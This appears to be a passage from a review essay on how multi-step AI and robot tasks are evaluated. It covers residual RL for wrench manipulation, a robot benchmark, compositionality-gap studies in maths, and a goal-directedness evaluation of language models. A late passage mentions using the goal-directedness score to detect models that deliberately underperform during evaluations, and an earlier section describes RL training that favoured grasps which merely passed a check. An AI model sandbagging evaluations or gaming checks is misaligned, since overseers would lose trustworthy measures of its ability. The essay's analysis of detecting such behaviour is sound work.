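*Foresight Residual RL for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation with Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides all the figures that the software studies lack. In its simulation, a robot arm has to grasp a wrench, fit it onto a nut and turn the nut by at least 60 degrees. The gap between wrench and nut is less than two millimetres, and the wrench must stay on the nut during the turn.

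The "residual" in the paper's title refers to small corrections that a second controller adds to the movements π0 outputs. It does not refer to a gap between predicted and observed success. π0 is an existing model that converts camera images and instructions into robot actions. RL stands for reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error from rewards.

The researchers first tested each stage from states produced by an expert program, which had information about object positions that the learned controllers lacked. They then tested the whole task without the expert program's help. They ran 512 attempts across four random seeds for each controller. The table adds the product rule's prediction and the horizon residual.

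| Controller | Grasp | Fit | Turn | Predicted | Observed | Horizon residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, trained separately for each stage | 87.1% | 45.7% | 93.4% | 37% | 41.4% | −0.11 |
| π0 with corrections, rewarded for passing the stage | 98.4% | 92.2% | 99.2% | 90% | 54.5% | 0.50 |
| π0 with corrections, also rewarded for a good handoff | 95.7% | 91.4% | 99.8% | 87% | 85.6% | 0.02 |

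Training the corrections to pass each stage roughly doubled the success rate for fitting the wrench. The product rule predicts that the robot would then complete the whole task 90% of the time, but it did so only 54.5% of the time. A single π0 model trained on the whole task, without separate stages or corrections, did about as well, at 54.9%.

Almost all of this shortfall appears at the second stage. The robot completed the first two stages in 55.5% of attempts. Assuming it grasped the wrench as reliably as in the separate test, it fitted the wrench after 56% of its own successful grasps, compared with 92.2% of the expert's. Once the wrench was fitted, the robot almost always turned the nut. Someone who broke down the residual by stage would therefore conclude that fitting was the problem.

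The fault was in the grasp. The grasping test checked whether the robot held the wrench, but not whether the angle let it reach the nut properly. Since the reward depended only on passing, training favoured any passing grasp, even an awkward one. The pass rate for grasping rose from 87.1% to 98.4% while the grasps became less useful for the next stage.

Liu and colleagues corrected this by changing the training reward. For each handoff between stages, they collected 2,560 successful end states and ran the next stage five times from each. They used the results to train a predictor to estimate from camera images how likely the next stage is to succeed. They then multiplied the reward for passing a stage by this estimate. They trained the last stage first and worked backwards, so that each stage could be trained to end in states from which the next was likely to succeed.

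After this training, the separate stage scores were about the same as before, but end-to-end success rose to 85.6% and the residual almost disappeared. The robot had learned to hold the wrench better. It had no additional means of coordinating the stages while it worked, because the final tests did not use the predictor.

The predictor's estimates support this explanation. Its average estimate of the chance that a grasp would lead to a successful fit was 0.64 for the original π0, 0.32 after the ordinary training and 0.73 after the new training. These estimates are too low, since the robot fitted the wrench after more than half of the grasps in the 0.32 group, but they rank the three versions in the same order as the end-to-end results. The comparison doesn't fully isolate grasping, because the new method also retrained the fitting stage. Pairing the new grasps with the old fitting controller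 would show how much each stage contributed.

The first row of the table shows a different problem with clean starts, which is that a correct state supplied by an evaluator is not always easy to continue from. The original π0 fitted the wrench in 45.7% of tests that began from the expert's grasps, but it completed both fitting and turning in 61.5% of tests that began without the expert's help. Two stages cannot both succeed more often than one of them does under the same conditions. The expert's grasps were probably harder for this controller to continue from than its own, although a difference in the time allowed could also matter.

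### Hidden quality in intermediate results

A stricter pass mark for grasping would have removed the shortfall without any new training. If the test had counted only grasps from which the robot could fit the wrench as reliably as from the expert's, the grasping score would have been about 60% instead of 98.4%. The product rule would then have predicted 55% success for the whole task, almost exactly what the researchers observed. The residual of 0.50 measured grasp quality that the component test had left out.

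The same thing can happen in software and research. The MONAI patch could have fully fixed the reported bug and still been a poor basis for the next fix, much like the code in the invented study that passed its test but saved unusable results. In both cases, an evaluator who trusts the passing result may attribute the later failure to integration.

Evaluators can check for this by running a competent next stage from the agent's intermediate result, as Liu and colleagues did from each end state. For a research task, they could give the agent's result files to a reference analysis program or an experienced researcher. If the next stage often fails, the earlier component is worse than its score suggests. Horstmann and colleagues instead gave correct inputs to the agent's later code, which tests the later component. Using both tests would show which side of a handoff is at fault.

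Integration could reasonably be defined as leaving a good state for the next step, but even then the robot's result gives little reason to expect a general ability. The robot learned which grasps suit one tool and one following movement, in a simulation with five wrench sizes. To show a broader skill, the same robot would have to produce better handoffs in tasks it had not trained on, and Liu and colleagues tested only one task.

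### A product for nine robot systems

*A Diagnostic Benchmark for Embodied Mind, Physical Action, and Mind-Action Composition* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies a form of the product rule to robots more broadly. Its benchmark, Mind2Act World, has 30 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. Ten mainly test memory and reasoning, ten mainly test physical execution, and ten require both. In one of the tasks that require both, the robot must cook ingredients in a remembered order and turn down the heat at the right temperature.

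They suggest multiplying a system's success rates on the first two groups as a reference point. The product is the expected success rate on the combined tasks if each task required one success of each kind and the two were independent. The table shows this product, calculated from their published results. The first three systems are language models that control the robot through software tools, and the other six are robot models trained on demonstrations of the tasks.

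| System | Memory tasks | Execution tasks | Predicted | Observed on combined tasks | Horizon residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 52.7% | 39.0% | 20.6% | 12.0% | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 11.0% | 8.7% | 1.0% | 0% | infinite |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | 9.7% | 0.4% | 0% | infinite |
| KinRT | 4.4% | 13.6% | 0.6% | 2.9% | −1.6 |
| π0.5 | 3.5% | 12.0% | 0.4% | 3.6% | −2.1 |
| G0.5 | 1.9% | 13.4% | 0.3% | 2.3% | −2.2 |
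| X-VLA | 1.0% | 19.6% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0 |
| InternW0 | 5.4% | 17.6% | 1.0% | 3.0% | −1.1 |
| FastWAM | 0.9% | 7.4% | 0.1% | 0.5% | −2.0 |

The most capable system appears bad at combining skills, and most of the weak ones appear remarkably good at it, probably because the component scores come from the wrong tasks. The combined tasks don't consist of a memory task followed by an execution task from the other two groups. At the easiest level, some involve a single order or item and need very little memory, so a robot that fails nearly all the memory tasks can still complete them by repeating a practised movement. For KinRT, π0.5 and G0.5, two of the ten combined tasks account for more than 80% of the successes. The infinite values for DeepSeek and Gemini mean little, because each had only 300 attempts and a predicted rate of 1% or less.

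GPT-6 Astra's shortfall grows with difficulty. On easy tasks the product is 28% and the observed rate is 26%, so the residual is close to zero. On medium tasks the figures are 19.5% and 7%, and on hard tasks they are 15% and 3%, which gives a residual of 1.6. But the harder combined tasks have more operations, and the product includes only one success of each kind. If a hard task required two of each, the prediction would be about 2%, slightly below the observed 3%, so ordinary compounding could account for the whole increase.

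Huang and colleagues present combining reasoning and action as the main open problem, but in the three systems they examined most closely, only 6% to 11% of failures began with a mistake in using the outcome of one action to choose the next. Physical execution was the largest category of failure for all three, accounting for 55.3% of failures for GPT-6 Astra. Many attempts ended before the robot had to combine reasoning and action, so these figures don't show how well it would have done later in the task.

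They acknowledge that comparing different groups of tasks cannot isolate the performance lost by combining skills, and they plan an experiment that could. It would give the robot the information it otherwise has to remember in some runs, replace its own movements with scripted ones in others, and do both in a third set. If the robot still failed often with both kinds of help, neither memory nor physical skill could explain the failures. Evaluators would still need to check that each scripted movement left the objects in a state from which the next could succeed.

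## Multi-step mathematics where models solve every step but fail the problem

Questions in mathematics and general knowledge often divide into sub-questions with short answers, so researchers can easily test many steps. Since 2022 they have repeatedly found models that answer every part of a question and still get the whole question wrong. In OracleLadder, the most detailed of these studies, this happened on a third to a half of the problems, even after the researchers supplied the intermediate answers. The study's checks suggest much of this result comes from untested work in the final step, wrong answer keys and the way the researchers chose the problems.

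### The compositionality gap

Press and colleagues (2022) introduced the measure in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*. They asked OpenAI's GPT-3 models questions that require two facts, where the first is needed to find the second. The compositionality gap is the share of these questions a model gets wrong, counting only those whose two parts it answers correctly when asked separately. The gap did not shrink as the GPT-3 models got larger.

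Some of this gap can come from unreliable knowledge. *Composition Collapse* (2026) points out that a model that answers a question correctly once may not produce the same fact again inside a longer question. Suppose a model gets each of two parts right 80% of the time, depending on the wording. Even when it has answered both parts correctly on their own, it would get only 64% of the combined questions right, a 36-point gap without any failure to combine. The paper's protocol therefore checks that a model knows each fact under several wordings before testing the combination.

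In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) repeated the test on later models. One of their tasks gives a book's title and asks for the year its author was born. The table shows the gap across four tasks, with 100 examples of each. Sizes are in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model.

| Models compared | Compositionality gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, from 1 to 405 billion | 72% → 39% |
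| OLMo 2, from 1 to 32 billion | 74% → 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning counterpart, R1 | 41% → 31% |
| GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% → 18% |

Here the gap did shrink as models got larger, although Llama 3 showed no improvement between 70 and 405 billion parameters. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate work before they answer, had smaller gaps. The prompts led the other models to give only the answer, so part of their gap may come from having no space for intermediate work. Research agents are much less limited in this way.

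A correct answer to the combined question doesn't always show that a model combined the steps. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for traces of the intermediate result inside a small Llama model. They found such traces in some tasks, but when the model correctly gave the birth year of a film's director, they detected no sign of the director. The model may have learned a direct link from film to year. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) reports the opposite case. Models of every size tested recalled single facts almost perfectly but did no better than chance on questions that joined them, which the paper attributes to their training data. Both findings suggest that success depends partly on which combinations appeared in a model's training data.

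### Chained school problems

Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, applied the product rule to pairs of problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The answer to the first problem becomes a number in the second. If a model solves a share S₁ of the first problems and S₂ of the second ones when they stand alone, the reasoning gap is

Δ = S_comp − S₁ × S₂,

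where S_comp is the share of pairs it solves. A shortfall makes Δ negative. Multiplying averages is safer here than in AstaBench, because the pairs join unrelated problems and a hard first problem says little about the second.

Most models scored lower end to end than their scores on single problems predicted. In four model families, this gap was 2 to 12 times as large for the cheaper version as for the expensive one, although their scores on single problems were often close. The highest multiples are not very reliable, since each gap has a standard error of roughly 1.6 points for a model that scores 90% on 1,200 problems.

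Hosseini and colleagues found that several models solved the first problem in a pair less often when the second was also in the prompt, and that some failed the second after solving the first. The models overlooked details such as "per month". Training Gemma 2 27B for longer on GSM8K kept improving its score on single problems but lowered its score on pairs, which supports the idea that easy component tests can hide differences in skill. More mathematical training did not reliably help. One small specialised model scored above 80% on harder competition-level problems but solved fewer than 60% of the school-level pairs.

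In *AgentCoMa*, Alazraki, Chen and colleagues (2025) found little or no gap on MultiArith, an older set of arithmetic problems, but a large gap on their own questions, which combine common sense with one arithmetic operation. Across 61 models, the median score on these questions was nearly 75% for solving both parts separately and 42% for solving the combined question.

One of the combined questions gives the sizes of a tiled kitchen and a carpeted bedroom and asks how much floor you will mop. A model that adds both areas gets it wrong because carpet isn't mopped. The separate common-sense question asks for the relevant choice directly, so no separate question tests whether a model can detect that a choice is needed. This may be why models tended to activate only the neurons associated with mathematics on the combined questions.

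The shortfall was also larger in weaker models. Alazraki and colleagues give detailed results for 16 models, from which the horizon residual can be calculated by taking predicted success as the share of questions where a model solved both parts. The residual is 0.53 to 0.82 for the six models that solved both parts less than 75% of the time, and 0.21 to 0.55 for the other ten. Ordinary people had no shortfall. They solved 83% of the combined questions and both parts of 79%, although different people answered the parts and the whole.

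### The OracleLadder test

OracleLadder comes from *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, published in September 2026 by researchers at Harvard and two other universities. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking acted as a teacher and wrote a roadmap for each of 354 problems, most of them at competition level. A roadmap lists intermediate goals, called milestones, and averages 2.2 of them per problem. A model first attempts each milestone alone, then the whole problem under three conditions:

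1. with no help
2. with the roadmap
3. with the roadmap and the correct answer to every milestone

The model gets eight attempts at each milestone and eight at the problem under each condition, and one correct attempt counts as a success. Software checks the answers using symbolic algebra.

Each problem that a model fails without help falls into one of five categories. If the model solved every milestone in isolation, the problem is a roadmap gap when the roadmap is enough to solve it, a milestone-execution gap when the model also needs the milestone answers, and a composition gap when neither kind of help is enough. If the model missed a milestone, the problem is a missing-milestone gap when either kind of help leads to a solution and a capability gap when neither does.

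The researchers tested six models, including the base version of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and two versions that they trained further by reinforcement learning. OutcomeRL was rewarded only for solving whole problems, while MilestoneRL was also rewarded for reaching milestones. The table gives the number of problems in each category.

| Model | Solved without help | Composition | Roadmap | Milestone execution | Capability | Missing milestone |
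|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 76 | 171 | 42 | 23 | 31 | 11 |
| OutcomeRL | 106 | 155 | 44 | 9 | 29 | 11 |
| MilestoneRL | 96 | 167 | 40 | 19 | 22 | 10 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 161 | 118 | 33 | 14 | 22 | 6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52 | 171 | 38 | 21 | 57 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 143 | 125 | 25 | 6 | 46 | 9 |

The composition gap is the largest of the five categories for every model, at 33–48% of problems. GPT-5.5 reviewed the problems in this category and flagged 22–29% of them as grading errors. Without those, the category still covers 24–37% of all problems.

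### Differences between the models

If the composition gap reflected a separate ability, some models with similar mathematical skill should have different gaps. The next table orders the models by their score on 100 hard problems from MATH, a standard competition-level benchmark. The last column counts only the problems where a model solved every milestone but failed the full problem without help.

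| Model | MATH score | Composition gap, all problems | After removing grading errors | Composition gap, last group only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 45.4% | 48.3% | 36.7% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.5% | 48.3% | 37.0% | 74% |
| MilestoneRL | 63.4% | 47.2% | 36.4% | 74% |
| OutcomeRL | 65.4% | 43.8% | 32.5% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 85.5% | 35.3% | 25.4% | 80% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 88.6% | 33.3% | 24.3% | 72% |

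Models with higher MATH scores almost always have smaller composition gaps, as we would expect if the gap mostly reflected general mathematical ability. The last column barely changes between models, which means that a model's composition gap depends largely on how many problems it solves without help. This comparison could hide some real differences, because the problems that a strong model fails to solve without help are probably harder than those a weak model fails to solve.

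### The untested final step

The last step of each roadmap, which the researchers call the integration step, leads to the answer to the whole problem. They left it out of the milestone tests and the prompts because it would give the answer away. A model can therefore solve every tested milestone and still lack the skill for the last step.

A model given the correct milestone answers only has to complete this final step. If it fails, it has failed a single step despite starting from correct results, which would count as a component failure in the other studies. One could define integration as the skill of drawing a conclusion from given results, but the final step in a mathematics problem can also contain a difficult new argument.

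The published success rates give a rough horizon residual. MilestoneRL solved 19.5% of attempts when given the roadmap and the milestone answers, which I use as its score for the final step. It solved 14.5% with the roadmap alone, when it also had to work out the milestones. Even if it solved every milestone on every attempt, the residual would be only ln(0.195/0.145), or 0.30. If it solved each milestone 87% of the time, ordinary compounding would explain the whole difference. By this estimate, any loss from joining the steps is small.

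Some roadmaps also leave out intermediate work. Two of the paper's authors examined 100 problems that MilestoneRL had failed under every condition and judged that the roadmaps for 50 of them were missing a step. Given new roadmaps for 45 of these, the model solved 17, but it also solved seven of the 17 without any help, so the new roadmaps can account for at most ten.

A small test on programming problems found no composition gap. The model received working helper functions and a plan for the whole program, and it solved all ten problems. A reference program had passed each problem's tests, so none of the problems was impossible. This was the only setting where the researchers described the whole plan and checked it, but ten problems are few, and the teacher had failed to produce a valid plan for 21 others. On one problem, the model passed in seven of eight attempts with the plan alone but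 only two of eight when it also had the helper functions.

### Eight attempts at each step

Scoring milestones by pass@8, which counts a milestone as solved if at least one of eight attempts succeeds, introduces a separate error. A model can solve one milestone in its second attempt and another in its seventh, but to solve the whole problem without supplied answers, it has to get both right in the same attempt.

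*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* gives the general inequality. If two independent steps succeed in single attempts with probabilities a₁ and a₂, both strictly between zero and one, then for two or more attempts

1 − (1 − a₁a₂)ᴷ < [1 − (1 − a₁)ᴷ] × [1 − (1 − a₂)ᴷ].

The left side is the chance of solving the whole problem in at least one of K attempts, and the right side is the chance of solving each step at least once. Suppose a problem has two steps and a model solves each in 20% of attempts. In eight attempts, it solves a given step at least once with probability 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%, so it has a 69% chance of solving both, possibly in different attempts. It solves both in the same attempt only 4% of the time, so its chance of solving the whole problem in eight attempts is 1 − 0.96⁸, or 28%. Comparing 69% with 28% would give a horizon residual of 0.91 for a model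 that combines the steps perfectly. Multiplying single-attempt rates avoids this error, because the prediction and the result are then both 4%.

The size of the pass@K error depends on how much problems differ in difficulty. On pairs of unrelated MATH problems, eight reasoning models solved an average of 8.2% in one attempt and 33.3% in the most attempts they were given, which was 32 or 128. If every pair had an 8.2% chance of being solved on each attempt, 32 attempts would have solved more than 90% of them. Most pairs must therefore have been much easier or much harder than the average, and the error is zero for steps that a model always or never solves.

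In OracleLadder, the error affects both the condition with no help and the one with only the roadmap. It can create a milestone-execution gap where no special weakness exists. For example, a model might succeed 20% of the time on each of two steps and always succeed on the final step. If the roadmap doesn't change these rates, there is about a 36% chance that the model will pass both milestones, fail all eight attempts in each of these two conditions, and then succeed when given the answers.

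The error does not explain failures when the model is given the milestone answers, because it no longer needs to solve the milestones. It therefore can't explain the composition gap as long as the models use those answers, which they may not always do. DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 163 problems with the correct milestone answers, 160 with answers taken from other problems, and 169 with the roadmap alone, so it seems to have redone much of the work.

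### Problems chosen for their gap

The researchers began with 2,000 problems, and the teacher wrote valid roadmaps for 1,024. They kept a problem only if Qwen3-8B-Base failed the full problem in all eight attempts but solved every milestone at least once, which left 731. Requiring at least two milestones reduced the set to 354. This selection partly explains the base model's large composition gap, because it kept only problems that had already shown one.

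Selecting on the residual keeps some problems that the model failed by chance. On new attempts under the original length limit, Qwen3-8B-Base solved 64 of the 354 problems without help, although it had failed all of them during selection.

The same rule also selects problems with wrong reference answers. A model will almost always fail such a problem, however easy it is, so the problem meets the first condition. The second condition filters out wrong milestone answers, because the model has to match each one once. Grading is therefore more likely to be faulty for the whole problem than for its parts. If one problem in ten had a wrong reference answer, those 35 problems could make up 21% of a composition gap of 171 and 30% of a gap of 118. This would also explain why GPT-5.5 flagged the largest shares for the two strongest models.

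The 24–37% that remains after removing flagged problems is uncertain. GPT-5.5 and the two authors reviewed the same 74 MilestoneRL problems for grading errors. GPT-5.5 flagged only six of the 20 that the authors flagged, and nine that they didn't. If every problem that either flagged was misgraded, 39% of the 74 drop out, and MilestoneRL's composition gap falls from 47% of all problems to about 29%, compared with 36% in the published correction.

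The researchers repeated the selection with each of the six models in turn, and the ranking of the other models by composition gap stayed similar, with a mean rank correlation of 0.80. The ranking therefore doesn't depend much on the selecting model, but repeating the selection can't undo the original one, since every new set came from the same 354 problems. The size of the gap did change with the selecting model. For gpt-oss-20b, it ranged from 39% to 55% of problems, compared with 33% in the full set.

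They also built sets from MATH500 and the AIME competition, keeping problems that a different version of Qwen3-8B had failed four times. This time they did not require success on the milestones. The model solved all the milestones of only one problem in the two sets, so the composition gap contained one of 38 AIME problems and none of 35 MATH500 problems. These low counts cannot show that models combine steps well. A relevant roadmap still helped, raising success on AIME from 1% of attempts to 24%, while an irrelevant one raised it only to 2%.

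### Roadmaps from another writer

The categories also depend on how the teacher divides each problem, just as the horizon residual depends on the chosen stages. A second teacher model, Inkling, wrote new roadmaps for 53 of the problems. With the roadmap and its answers, gpt-oss-20b got the same result under both teachers in 87% of cases. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 wrote two roadmaps for each of 33 problems, one coarse and one about four times finer. The results agreed in 85% of cases. With the answers supplied, the model solved 13 problems using the coarse roadmaps and 12 using the fine ones. If missing intermediate steps had caused most of the failures, the finer roadmaps should have helped more.

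The category labels were far less stable. The researchers had Inkling write roadmaps with simpler answers for 39 problems and repeated the classification. The labels matched for 22 problems, all of which gpt-oss-20b had solved without help. None of the 12 problems originally labelled composition gaps kept the label. In 11 of them, the model still failed under every condition but now also missed a milestone, so they became capability gaps. Inkling's roadmaps had about seven milestones each, and gpt-oss-20b solved only 53% of them alone, compared with 94% of the original ones. When the researchers required only half the milestones, seven of 13 composition gaps kept the label.

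### The cases that survived inspection

In the audit of 100 failed problems, both authors independently classified 18 as genuine failures to combine sound milestones, but further tests showed that even these were unreliable evidence of such failures. A new run of MilestoneRL solved 11 of them, six without help. The researchers then gave all 18 to Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b with the roadmap and milestone answers, graded the responses by hand, and found that five problems had defective reference answers. Qwen3-8B solved 16 at least once, and gpt-oss-20b solved all 18.

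One of Qwen3-8B's two remaining failures came from a roadmap with wrong milestone answers. In the other, which is the clearest case in the study, Qwen3-8B solved both milestones in all eight separate attempts but got the area wrong all eight times when given both answers. gpt-oss-20b found the correct area, 19/4, in six of eight attempts. Even here, the failure could lie in the final calculation, which nobody tested separately.

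## Block-building tests that read the shortfall as lack of goal-directedness

The mathematics studies treat a model that solves every part but fails the whole as unable to combine the parts. Everitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind explain a similar shortfall differently in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (April 2025), arguing that a model can have the skills a task requires without fully using them. They define goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses its capabilities towards a given goal. To measure it, they predict a model's performance on a whole task from its performance on the parts, and they interpret the shortfall from this prediction as a lack of effort.

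### Four tasks with blocks

Eight language models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic worked in a simulated world where they could pick up, stack and measure blocks using text commands. Each measurement contained a random error, and a model could take any number of measurements. In one published run, four readings of the same block ranged from 7.08 to 10.20 cm.

| Task | What the model has to do | Subtasks behind the prediction |
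|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and build the highest possible tower from two of them | Estimating |
| Cognitive Effort | Given the heights, say how to divide all the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible | Listing, evaluating, selecting |
| Plan and Execute | Solve the same problem and build the towers | Listing, evaluating, selecting, building |
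| Combined Task | Measure the blocks, then choose and build the two towers | All five |

Everitt and colleagues tested the five subtasks separately. A model had to estimate the height of one block, list all the ways to divide the blocks into two towers, work out the tower heights for a given division, select the best division, and build a specified division. The tasks used three, four or five blocks, with 30 random seeds for each setting.

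### Prediction by simulation

The product rule doesn't suit these tasks because the result is a height, not a pass or a fail, and many subtask errors don't affect it. In one height-estimation run, Gemini 1.5 Flash averaged three readings and missed the true height by 0.2 cm, which the software logged as a failure. But if a model has to divide three blocks of 9.35, 7.91 and 6.39 cm into two towers, the best division puts the tallest block alone, and errors of 0.2 cm can't change which block is tallest. Multiplying pass rates would count these errors as failures even when the model built the best possible towers.

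Everitt and colleagues instead simulate what the model would build if it performed each subtask as well as it did in the separate tests. For the Combined Task, one simulated run goes like this:

1. Take the true block heights from one of the model's actual runs. Add to each height an error drawn at random from the model's estimation results.
2. Draw a number from its listing results, and pick that many divisions at random as the ones it would consider.
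3. Calculate the lower tower's height in each of these divisions from the estimated heights, add a random evaluation error, and choose the division that looks best.
4. Replace this choice with a slightly different division if the model's selection results call for it, and do the same for its building results.
5. Record the true height of the lower tower.

The predicted score is the average over 10,000 simulated runs. Choosing a division completely at random in each run gives a random score for comparison.

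The second step may make some predictions too low. In the listing test, which gave models the names of the blocks but not their heights, models missed a larger share of the possible divisions when there were more blocks. A model that can see the heights could ignore lopsided divisions, so missing one of those would rarely affect its result. The simulation picks divisions at random, so it doesn't account for this. A prediction that is too low makes the model look more goal-directed than it is.

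### The score

Goal-directedness is the model's improvement over random choice, divided by the improvement it would make if it fully used its skills:

Goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (predicted − random).

Suppose random choices give a tower of 14 cm on average, the simulation predicts 17 cm, and the model builds towers of 16 cm. The model's goal-directedness is (16 − 14)/(17 − 14), or 0.67. A score of 1 means the model did as well as its subtask results predict, and a score of 0 means it did no better than chance.

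Subtracting the random score makes the shortfall look much larger. The model reached 94% of the predicted height, which would give a horizon residual of only 0.06. It made two thirds of the predicted improvement over the random score, which gives a residual of ln(3/2), or 0.41. The second figure is more informative because even a model that ignored the heights would have reached 14 cm.

But the score is sensitive to errors in the prediction. If the correct prediction were 16.5 cm, goal-directedness would be 0.80, and if it were 17.5 cm, 0.57. The closer the prediction is to the random score, the more sensitive the result becomes. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, but they think that taking capability into account could in theory resolve some odd cases, such as a stone that supposedly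 craves cheese. A stone can't move, so its best possible performance is the same as its random performance. The formula then gives zero divided by zero, so the stone has no score.

### What the models did

No model was fully goal-directed on Information Gathering or the Combined Task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro came closest overall.

The most direct evidence of reduced effort is that models measured each block fewer times when they needed the heights for a larger task than when estimating a height was the whole task. In one run of the Combined Task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then continued without taking more. Its towers were not the best possible. Four of the blocks had given readings between 9.65 and 11.32 cm, too close to rank reliably from single readings with errors this large.

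A lower average doesn't always mean less effort. To build the highest tower from two blocks, a model only has to know which two are tallest. In another run, Gemini 1.5 Pro used its ten measurements efficiently, measuring the two most promising blocks four times each and the other two once each, and it built the best tower. Everitt and colleagues reply that fewer measurements would be justified if the models had still arranged the blocks optimally, but most did not.

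They also considered whether models do worse in the full task because its record is longer. They gave the Gemini models the subtasks one after another in a single conversation, so the record was at least as long as in the full task. The models generally did better this way than on the full task, and often about as well as when each subtask had its own conversation. However, Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse with the longer record in the Combined Task when there were four or more blocks.

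This control rules out length as the main cause for most of these models. It doesn't isolate effort, because the evaluators also did part of the work by telling the model which block to estimate next and waiting for an answer before moving on. This would help a model that is bad at deciding when it has measured enough as much as one that puts little effort into measuring.

On Information Gathering, the researchers told Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter. Encouragement improved its performance and discouragement worsened it, especially with five blocks, but even the encouraged model remained far below the prediction.

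### The evidence for a stable trait

Everitt and colleagues suggest that goal-directedness is an intrinsic property of a model and largely independent of the task. Their main evidence is that the models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. They also compared goal-directedness with results from two other tests. In one, a tower fell and the model could rebuild it. The other counted how many measurements a model took when its only task was to estimate heights.

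These two tests give less support than they first seem to. The rebuilding test matched the order except for the Gemini models, which made up at least three of the eight, so the match covers at most five models. The number of measurements matched except for Gemini 1.5 Flash, but only when the researchers used the median. They reasonably chose the median because weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating themselves, but the average showed much less of a pattern.

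The four main tasks also share components, since the Combined Task uses all five subtasks and the other three tasks use some of the same results. If a model did unusually well on the height-estimation tests by chance, its predicted score would be too high in both Information Gathering and the Combined Task, and its measured goal-directedness would be too low in both. The ordering of models would therefore be somewhat similar across tasks even without an underlying trait. It is hard to tell how similar without retesting each subtask for each task.

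When several models do about equally well on the whole task, the one with the best subtask results gets the lowest goal-directedness score. In Plan and Execute, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a division when that was all they had to do, but they did no better than the other models on the whole task, so they received lower scores. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also made mistakes on the whole task, but they scored very high because their subtask results predicted those mistakes.

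Several models reached full goal-directedness on Cognitive Effort but fell short on other tasks. Goal-directedness could still be a stable trait, since an easy task might not reveal a moderate lack of effort, and the models could still rank in the same order on each task. But a full score on one task is weak evidence about goal-directedness on another.

Everitt and colleagues distinguish goal-directedness from capability because the models rank very differently on the two. They did not run a factor analysis, and eight models, with fewer on tasks that some failed to understand, would be too few for a convincing one (a later section explains what such a test requires). They acknowledge that establishing the trait would ideally take hundreds of tasks in tens of domains. So far the evidence is that the models rank similarly across tasks in one simulated environment.

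The measure also leaves little room to rank newer models. *GDM paper*, a forum post about the study, puts Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 above 95% and GPT-4 above 70%, and argues that the measure can't show whether later models are more goal-directed until there are tasks on which they fall short. The post suggests using the score to detect models that aren't trying during an evaluation or are deliberately underperforming. That would be a good use, since detecting an unexpected drop in one model's score doesn't require ranking many models by a trait.

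### Unwilling or unable

The shortfall has at least two possible causes. A model may be able to use a skill within the larger task but stop early, or it may be unable to coordinate the skill with the rest of the task. Either would lower the actual score without changing the predicted one.

Everitt and colleagues favour the first explanation partly because the models' written reasoning nearly always described the right approach, which was to measure the blocks and then compare ways of stacking them. But in three of the four tasks, all the models needed a hint before they reliably understood that the first division they thought of might not be the best. The hint supplied part of the plan, so the transcripts don't show that the models would have worked out the whole approach by themselves.

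A correct description is also weaker evidence of ability than it sounds. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) tested Google's Gemma2 27B on a problem where the model repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. One good rule is to add a bonus to each option's average payoff, larger for options tried less often, and pick the highest total. The researchers asked the model to calculate these totals and then act on them. It identified the best option in 89% of its calculations, but it often chose the option that looked best among those it had already tried. The researchers describe the model as incapable of acting on what it knows. Everitt and colleagues would presumably call a similar result a lack of goal-directedness, and we can't tell from the behaviour alone which interpretation is right.

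*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) found that more recent models show a gap between describing a problem and dealing with it. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 each managed an importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks, under 50 sets of conditions. Problems such as port congestion or a failing supplier could be detected only through noisy signs, and each week the models had to write down what they believed was happening. The score has the same form as goal-directedness, with 0 set by a simple ordering rule that ignores the signs and 1 by a program that draws the best possible inferences from the same reports.

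All four models named 84% to 88% of the hidden problems, typically within a week, but their scores ranged from 0.62 to −0.23, and two did worse than the simple rule. These two named the problems slightly faster than the others. They also ran out of stock less often in the weeks when they had correctly identified a problem, so they were not neglecting the problems they saw. Deb and Krishnan interpret the transcripts as showing that these two models spent more on protection than it was worth. Sea freight costs $4 a unit and air freight $15, while each unit of unmet demand costs $20, so a model can easily lose money by reacting too strongly.

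Low effort is a poor explanation for that result. The models seem to have lacked the skill of choosing a response whose cost suits the problem, and the benchmark did not test that skill separately. Deb and Krishnan compare each model with an ideal reasoner, whereas Everitt and colleagues compare it with its own measured skills. The ideal reasoner is a program given the exact probabilities behind the simulation, while the models get only a general description of them, so part of the gap between the models' scores and 1 does not reflect how well they use their skills.

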